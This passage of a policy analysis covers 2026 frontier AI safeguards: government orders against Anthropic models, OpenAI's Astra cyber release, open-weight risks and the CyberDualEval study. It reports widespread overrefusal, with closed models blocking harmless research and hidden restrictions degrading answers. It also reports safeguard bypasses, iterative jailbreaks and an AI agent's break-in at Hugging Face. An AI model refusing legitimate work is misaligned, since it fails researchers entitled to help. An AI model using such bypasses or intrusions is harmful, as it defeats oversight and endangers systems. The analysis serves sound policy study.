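Anthropic is right that a single narrow bypass shouldn't be enough to take a model off the market. Cisco found weaknesses in all 15 models it tested, and the GAO got past the safeguards of all four chatbots it tested, so that standard would remove all of them. The government's concern could still have been reasonable if the bypass gave Fable abilities that other public models lacked. Comparing Fable with the bypass to those models without one would have settled this, but most of the public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic.

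On 26 June Commerce cleared Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, according to RANE. Fable 5 was back in use by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards.

### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. This time officials appear to have requested the restriction rather than ordered it, so they didn't need to claim a legal power. OpenAI agreed because it saw this as the best route to wider access, but it objected to making such vetting permanent.

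The administration seems to have given no detailed public reason for the limit. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk, but that rating requires safeguards and doesn't by itself rule out a public release. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Without a stated requirement, OpenAI couldn't know which further test or safeguard would have ended the limit.

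### OpenAI's first "Critical" models

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest public example of delay. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unfinished model had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked the slowdown to this early evidence and to the break-in at Hugging Face. It had stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in, and it didn't restart one large training run until 28 August.

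Further tests confirmed the rating. Working with experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found and used two unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test known ones. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, but that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

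Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public launch version could do defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk face stricter refusals, and another system can stop the model when the model appears to be acting without authorisation. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

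*GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model for security teams that OpenAI introduced in November and offered through its trusted-access programme, Daybreak. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and UK AISI's December range result supports that rating.

The process followed the order that a threshold is meant to impose: a warning, a pause, more tests, new safeguards and then a restricted release. Its weak point is the final judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable. OpenAI made that judgement itself, after writing the threshold and running most of the tests. It has published a refusal rate and descriptions of its safeguards, but the Critical threshold sets no number for how strong those safeguards must be. Before release, OpenAI could have set a maximum success rate for a given number of attempts to bypass the safeguards and asked an outside team to check it.

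### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans work because the model runs on the developer's computers. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can remove it with further training.

In earlier tests of eight open-weight models, Cisco's attacks in longer conversations succeeded between 26 per cent of the time for a small Google model and 93 per cent for Mistral Large-2, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports that the researchers linked the differences partly to how much developers prioritised alignment, meaning how well a model follows human intentions and values. The figures can help a business choose a model for customer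 service, but they are of little use for assessing the risk from an attacker who can retrain the model first.

A developer also can't fix a mistake after publishing a model's weights. Suppose users of a closed model discover four serious bypasses a year and the developer closes each one within two days. Attackers then have a working bypass for up to eight days a year. If the weights are public, attackers can keep using a bypass for as long as anyone has a copy of the model.

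The decision to publish weights should therefore depend on what the model can do after testers have removed its refusals and trained it further. If that version helps attackers little more than the best model they can already download, publication adds little risk. If the tests are inconclusive, waiting is more valuable than it would be for a closed model, because later evidence can change the decision only before the weights are published. A developer can offer the model through its own service in the meantime, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. But Moonshot planned to publish the weights only 11 days later, which left time for some cyber tests but not for an uplift study.

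Governments have the same problem with timing. The order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could switch off one service. A similar order against a published model would leave every downloaded copy working, and American export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on closed models can achieve. If open-weight models keep catching up within months, withholding an ability only delays public access to it, and the delay is useful only if defenders use that time to fix their systems.

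## Keeping legitimate research possible

A question about how a virus spreads could come from a vaccine designer, a public health officer, a student or, very rarely, someone planning an attack. Most safeguards are based on the question because there is little reliable information about the person asking it. So measures to stop attackers also restrict honest users, who get blocked answers or late access. Some can't join the vetted groups that get more access. Independent testers also take on legal risk.

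### What the checks cost honest users

In the best-known case, The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, a rodent-borne virus that can kill people. The story apparently comes from the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's article doesn't include the researchers' questions, which Claude model they used, or any reply from Anthropic.

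The outbreak was probably the one on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* (Stobbe, 2026) covered on 9 May. Around the same time, a forum user, pell, reported in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* that Claude Opus 4.7 had paused a chat after being asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. According to the notice, which offered an older model, the filters sometimes pause safe chats. So Claude plausibly refused reasonable questions from the CDC too.

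It is less clear how CDC staff had access to Claude. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reported that their parent department had told employees earlier in the year that they could no longer log in to Claude through its systems, under the government-wide phase-out of Anthropic's products. The researchers may have had personal accounts or an exemption. If some of them lost their logins in the phase-out, the cause was a political dispute rather than a false alarm.

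Anthropic's closest public answer concerns a later model, Claude Fable 5, and doesn't mention the CDC. In August, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because blocking too little could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The choice is defensible, but it restricted biologists' use of the model so that other people could have it sooner. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

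The current rules are looser but still restrictive. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology, because they pass a large share of questions on virology, toxicology and drug design to the weaker Claude Opus 5. The filters also read attached files and search results, so a scientist can trigger a block with a paper someone else wrote. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake. It says these mistakes are rarest in the categories where it charges.

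AI researchers had a different problem when Fable 5 came out, because Anthropic had restricted the model's help with developing rival leading models and hidden those restrictions from users. Anthropic soon made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden block can do more harm than the wasted time a visible one causes, because a researcher may mistake a deliberately limited answer for the model's best, which can ruin an experiment.

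After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so they ran open-weight models instead. The attacking agent had run with loosened safeguards, while the defenders had to work with the public ones. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) uses this case to introduce its study of how models handle security requests.

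Government checks have also delayed access. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept both models offline from 12 June to 1 July. An official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first set of changes as inadequate during those weeks (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that when Fable 5 returned, its new cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

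The order could also have divided research teams by nationality. Harvard Law Review explains that its definition of a foreign national covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident. If Anthropic had been able to restore the models for Americans alone, a university laboratory might have had to keep them from some of its doctoral students.

Independent testers face a further difficulty because good testing looks like an attack. When GAO investigators secretly sought attack plans from four chatbots, they triggered safeguards that included an account suspension. A federal auditor can carry on, but a graduate student may lose access to the tool and could face a claim for breaking the company's terms of use. Anthropic also blocks any attempt to extract a Fable model's reasoning. This makes the model harder to copy but hinders outsiders who want to check the reasoning for signs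 that the model has recognised a test.

### Why most flags are false alarms

If dangerous requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. A second, more careful check of the flagged requests keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

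| Stage | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 86 | About 1,000 | About 8% |

The first classifier wrongly flags about 526 requests for every one it flags correctly, even though it sounds excellent. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000. Anthropic's test of its nuclear classifier was far too small to establish an error rate that low.

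The second check removes 98 per cent of the wrong flags, but if the system releases every request that the check clears, 14 or 15 dangerous requests get through instead of five. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A developer might accept it for online fraud but keep the stricter filter for biological weapons.

Fewer false alarms also make human review possible. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag, it would take about 4,200 hours to review the first classifier's flags, but only about 90 hours to review those left after both checks. If the 10 million requests were one day's traffic, the review would need about 520 people in the first case and 11 or 12 in the second.

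A low average rate of false alarms can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 50,000 of 10 million requests, or 0.5 per cent. If working biologists send 100,000 of those requests and have 40,000 wrongly blocked, the error rate is 40 per cent for biologists but only about 0.1 per cent for everyone else. This could make the product nearly useless to biologists, so the developer should publish separate rates for the professions most likely to trigger the filter, as well as the overall rate.

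### Whether filters separate low-risk from high-risk security requests

*CyberDualEval* tests whether systems can make these distinctions in cybersecurity. Saebo and colleagues collected 430 known software flaws and made three requests about each: to find and explain the flaw, to produce a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw), and to produce an exploit that does something an attacker wants, such as stealing information.

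Explaining a flaw counts as safe and writing an exploit as risky, but a proof of concept can be either. It may only crash a program, or it may need little further work to become an attack. Three security experts therefore scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those needing less work to turn into an attack. Saebo and colleagues treat scores of 1 and 2 as low-risk and 3 and 4 as high-risk, which makes 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones in total.

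To check that the scores were meaningful, they gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked for exploits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 15 of 27 tasks without a demonstration and on 26 with one scored 4. The other model improved from 21 to 26. Low-scoring demonstrations helped much less, which supports drawing the line between 2 and 3.

The study covered seven closed models and three open-weight ones. The table shows how often the closed models refused to write proofs of concept.

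| Closed models | Low-risk requests refused | High-risk requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 13% |

None of the seven models made the distinction well, and Opus 4.8 got it backwards. GPT-6 Astra behaved almost exactly as if it followed a crude rule of explaining flaws and refusing everything else. That rule would allow 73.3 per cent of the safe requests, and Astra allowed 72.4 per cent. Opus 5.5 allowed only 37.6 per cent. Since it refused every proof of concept, it must also have refused nearly half of the requests that involved only finding and explaining a flaw.

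The three open-weight models each refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests. On the tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, these models completed 62 to 68 per cent of the safe requests and 59 to 64 per cent of the risky ones. An attacker can get competent help from a model that is free to download, while a defender who relies on the strictest closed models cannot get help with a harmless demonstration. This weakens the case for blocking low-risk requests, but not the case for blocking abilities that only the closed models have.

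The results are better evidence of company policy than of the models' judgement, because the companies' filters, including automatic switches to weaker models, produced 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals. The companies may also have meant to block all proofs of concept. A narrower rule would be hard to apply, even for people. Pairs of the study's experts gave a proof of concept the same score only 52.5 per cent of the time, and disagreed about whether it was low-risk or high-risk in almost 18 per cent of cases.

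Letting users explain why they are asking doesn't solve the problem. On a smaller set of tasks, Saebo and colleagues added a sentence giving an innocent reason for the request, such as coursework or an authorised security test. The responses of three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones. Anyone can type such a sentence, so a system that relies on it helps liars as much as honest users. A developer that wants to treat defenders differently needs a way to verify who they are.

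### Options for reducing the cost

Each option in the table helps some honest users and leaves others where they were.

| Option | Main benefit | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filters | Fewer wrong blocks for the general public | Specialists whose ordinary work resembles the danger |
| Trusted access | Stronger abilities for vetted people | Small, new, foreign or unaffiliated teams |
| Logging in place of blocking | Answers without delay | People who can't let a company store their work |
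| Fixed review deadlines | A date that developers and users can plan around | Developers outside the review, and researchers awaiting individual vetting |
| Legal protection for testers | Freedom to look for flaws and report them | Testers in other countries or on legally secret subjects |
| Research exemptions in law | Lawful work with dangerous materials or models | People who can't document a research purpose |
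| Publishing methods without dangerous items | Outsiders can examine how a test works | Anyone who wants to repeat it exactly |

### Narrow filters

A broad filter can leave a lot of room for improvement. In its August update, Anthropic cut switches to the weaker model by 85 per cent by rewriting the rules that define forbidden biology, asking a range of experts to comment on them and retraining the classifier. If the hypothetical classifier improved as much without missing more dangerous requests, its wrong flags would fall from 50,000 to 7,500.

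Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use questions, but it hasn't published the catch rates before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the filter became more precise or just more permissive.

Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Professional biologists gained less because their questions are ambiguous. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that checks only the question may be unable to distinguish such work from an attack, however carefully its designers write the rules.

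### Trusted access

Vetting provides information that filters lack. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their plans. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers". It limits that programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls. An established laboratory can show such controls easily, but a two-person company or a university in a poor country may not be able to.

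Foreign teams may also have to wait longer. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, was open only to qualified customers in the United States when it launched in April 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Eligible organisations in other countries got access on 11 September, almost five months later (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*). A separate scheme is for vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

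Anthropic has moved more slowly with its strongest models. On 27 August it said that biologists and chemists would remain limited to its Opus models for the time being. It had just begun enrolling participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. For security work, defenders can apply to a Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus but not Fable. A vetted defender may therefore have to choose between a less restricted model and a more capable one.

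Credentials don't guarantee good intentions or safe work. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report*. These users would probably have looked convincing on an application form, though their work doesn't prove that any of them wanted a weapon.

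Thieves can also steal vetted users' accounts. If a programme had 10,000 vetted users and thieves took over one account in 1,000 each year, they would gain access to the stronger abilities through about ten accounts a year. So developers still need to monitor vetted users, and should give each group only the abilities its work requires, which for a vaccine laboratory would not include help writing exploits.

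Developers could reduce the unfairness by letting universities, national health agencies or professional bodies vouch for people, so that a small team doesn't need a contract with each company. They could also vet public health laboratories before an emergency, because an outbreak that doubles every week would grow sixteenfold during four weeks of paperwork.

### Logging in place of blocking

A developer can answer a doubtful question, record it and investigate later. Honest users lose no time, and reviewers can judge a request alongside the rest of the conversation. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals might block health researchers.

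According to the same source, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making poisons or building biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended their accounts, but only after they had read the answers. Logging is therefore a poor safeguard in biology when a single answer could matter. It works better against cyberattacks, which often take hours, so a quick alert can stop them partway.

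Even for cyber tasks, filters can intervene too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which filters stopped GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Opus 4.8 only after the model had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before it refused, whereas the newer GPT-6.1 Sol used 262. Stopping early gives attackers less help, but the filter then has less context for judging whether the user is an attacker.

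Logs also create a privacy problem. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to a service that stores them, and a company may not want outsiders reading its unpublished drug designs. A sensible compromise is to leave clearly harmless requests unlogged, log doubtful ones, and block only a small set of clearly dangerous ones. The service would keep the logs for a short time and strictly limit who can read them.

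### Fixed review deadlines

Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for reviewing a new model, whereas the June order against Fable 5 had no end date. Fable 5's withdrawal lasted only 19 days, but nobody could have planned an experiment around it. A deadline is most useful if officials also say what happens if they miss it. Otherwise they can keep asking for more time, and a developer that wants good relations with them may agree.

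The review can also slow research inside a company. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reads the August framework's reported limits on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff. Such limits might prevent accidents with a dangerous model, but they could also interrupt the safety research that the developer should do before release.

Smaller developers may not benefit from the deadline. Nolan reports that companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit them under the secret framework, and that some feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian-led federal framework, which she argues would be easier for the public to see and question.

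No such deadline seems to protect individual researchers, such as a vaccine designer who applies for trusted access or appeals against a wrong block. Developers could set a deadline for answering these requests without any change in the law.

### Legal protection for outside testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Both promises matter, because testers who are protected from lawsuits still can't do much without an account.

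Existing legal protections for researchers are incomplete. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The US Copyright Office's 2024 rule-making ended without an exemption for people who bypass technical protections to study generative AI for bias and similar faults. One reason was that account bans and terms of service, rather than copyright law, caused much of the researchers' trouble.

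A developer's promise can't override criminal law. If a tester got a model to produce an accurate account of nuclear weapon design, that account might be restricted data regardless of what the developer had agreed to. For such subjects, testers need a government contact who can take over a finding without first treating the tester as a suspect.

Protection for good-faith testing also needs limits, or an attacker could claim it after being caught. Under a workable scheme, testers might register in advance, stay within a stated scope, keep dangerous answers private and report them promptly. But registering with the companies would rule out surprise tests. The GAO's test was informative partly because the companies didn't know about it, so the rules should also let testers register with a trusted third party.

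### Research exemptions in law

Weapons law has long dealt with dual-use research. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans only pathogens of types and in quantities that have no "justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine laboratory can therefore hold a pathogen that would be illegal to keep at home. A similar rule for AI would allow or restrict research based on its purpose and setting instead of its topic.

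A research exemption is weak because someone has to check the user's purpose. An inspector can visit a laboratory and count its samples, but a chatbot's developer usually sees only text. Anthropic's five cases involved scientists, the people such an exemption would protect.

The EU's AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a model reaches the market. State laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to large developers, which has much the same effect for a university. These exemptions spare small research groups a lot of paperwork, but they don't help a biologist whose question a commercial filter has blocked, because no law requires the company to answer.

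Governments can also move some of the checking away from the model. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen customers' orders and stop a dangerous project at a step where the evidence is more concrete than a conversation. Strong controls there would make it safer for models to answer more questions. Gounder finds gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules for risky research, so developers have good reason not to depend on either yet.

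### Publishing methods while withholding dangerous test items

Outsiders can't judge a safety test if they know only that the model passed, but publishing every task would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by publishing how many tasks they used, who took part, how they scored the results and how uncertain the results are, along with a few harmless examples.

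*CyberDualEval* is a good model for subjects where the material is already fairly public. It draws on known software flaws and published collections, and its code is public, but the answer key for the analysis tasks is private. This approach works less well in biology, where the questions themselves may reveal which steps matter most.

Keeping a test hidden leaves out people who want to repeat it exactly, especially small developers and researchers in countries without a government testing institute. An evaluator could run the test for them on request and return only the score. The evaluator would have to limit repeat attempts, because a developer that could submit hundreds of versions might use the scores to gradually tune a model to the hidden questions.

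### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography research

In cryptography, attack is hard to separate from defence. Experts trust a cipher mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. A method that breaks a cipher is dangerous, but hiding the method can leave people relying on a cipher that no longer protects them.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Publication let people outside the company check how serious the attack was. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review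 Group, 2026) that it doesn't break the new US standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. By 3 December NIST had also assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

Other findings remain secret. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found, and Britain's cybersecurity agency says unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use are separate from the lattice work. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026).

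In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they announced no pause.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the leading cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. For example, if replacing a weak code everywhere takes five years, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody else independently finds the weakness, the chance that they find it before the replacement is finished is about 67 per cent. A pause by two American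 companies would do little to lower that chance, and might leave defenders unaware of which codes to replace first.

Continuing the research but restricting the details of attacks seems wiser than pausing the research, provided that the people who maintain the affected systems learn enough to fix them. The best argument for a pause is that a spy or thief could steal each new finding. If the two companies were years ahead of everyone else, not looking for weaknesses might keep them hidden. But UK AISI found that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so the weaknesses seem unlikely to stay hidden for long.

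The new safeguards will also affect cryptographers outside the two companies. If the filters treat all codebreaking alike, as most of the closed models in *CyberDualEval* did with proofs of concept, academics won't be able to use the strongest models to check the cryptographic systems that are supposed to replace weak ones. Trusted access for cryptographers would help, but only if it included researchers in other countries. European researchers helped design the new US standards, and a small team working with the NSA would probably leave most of them out.
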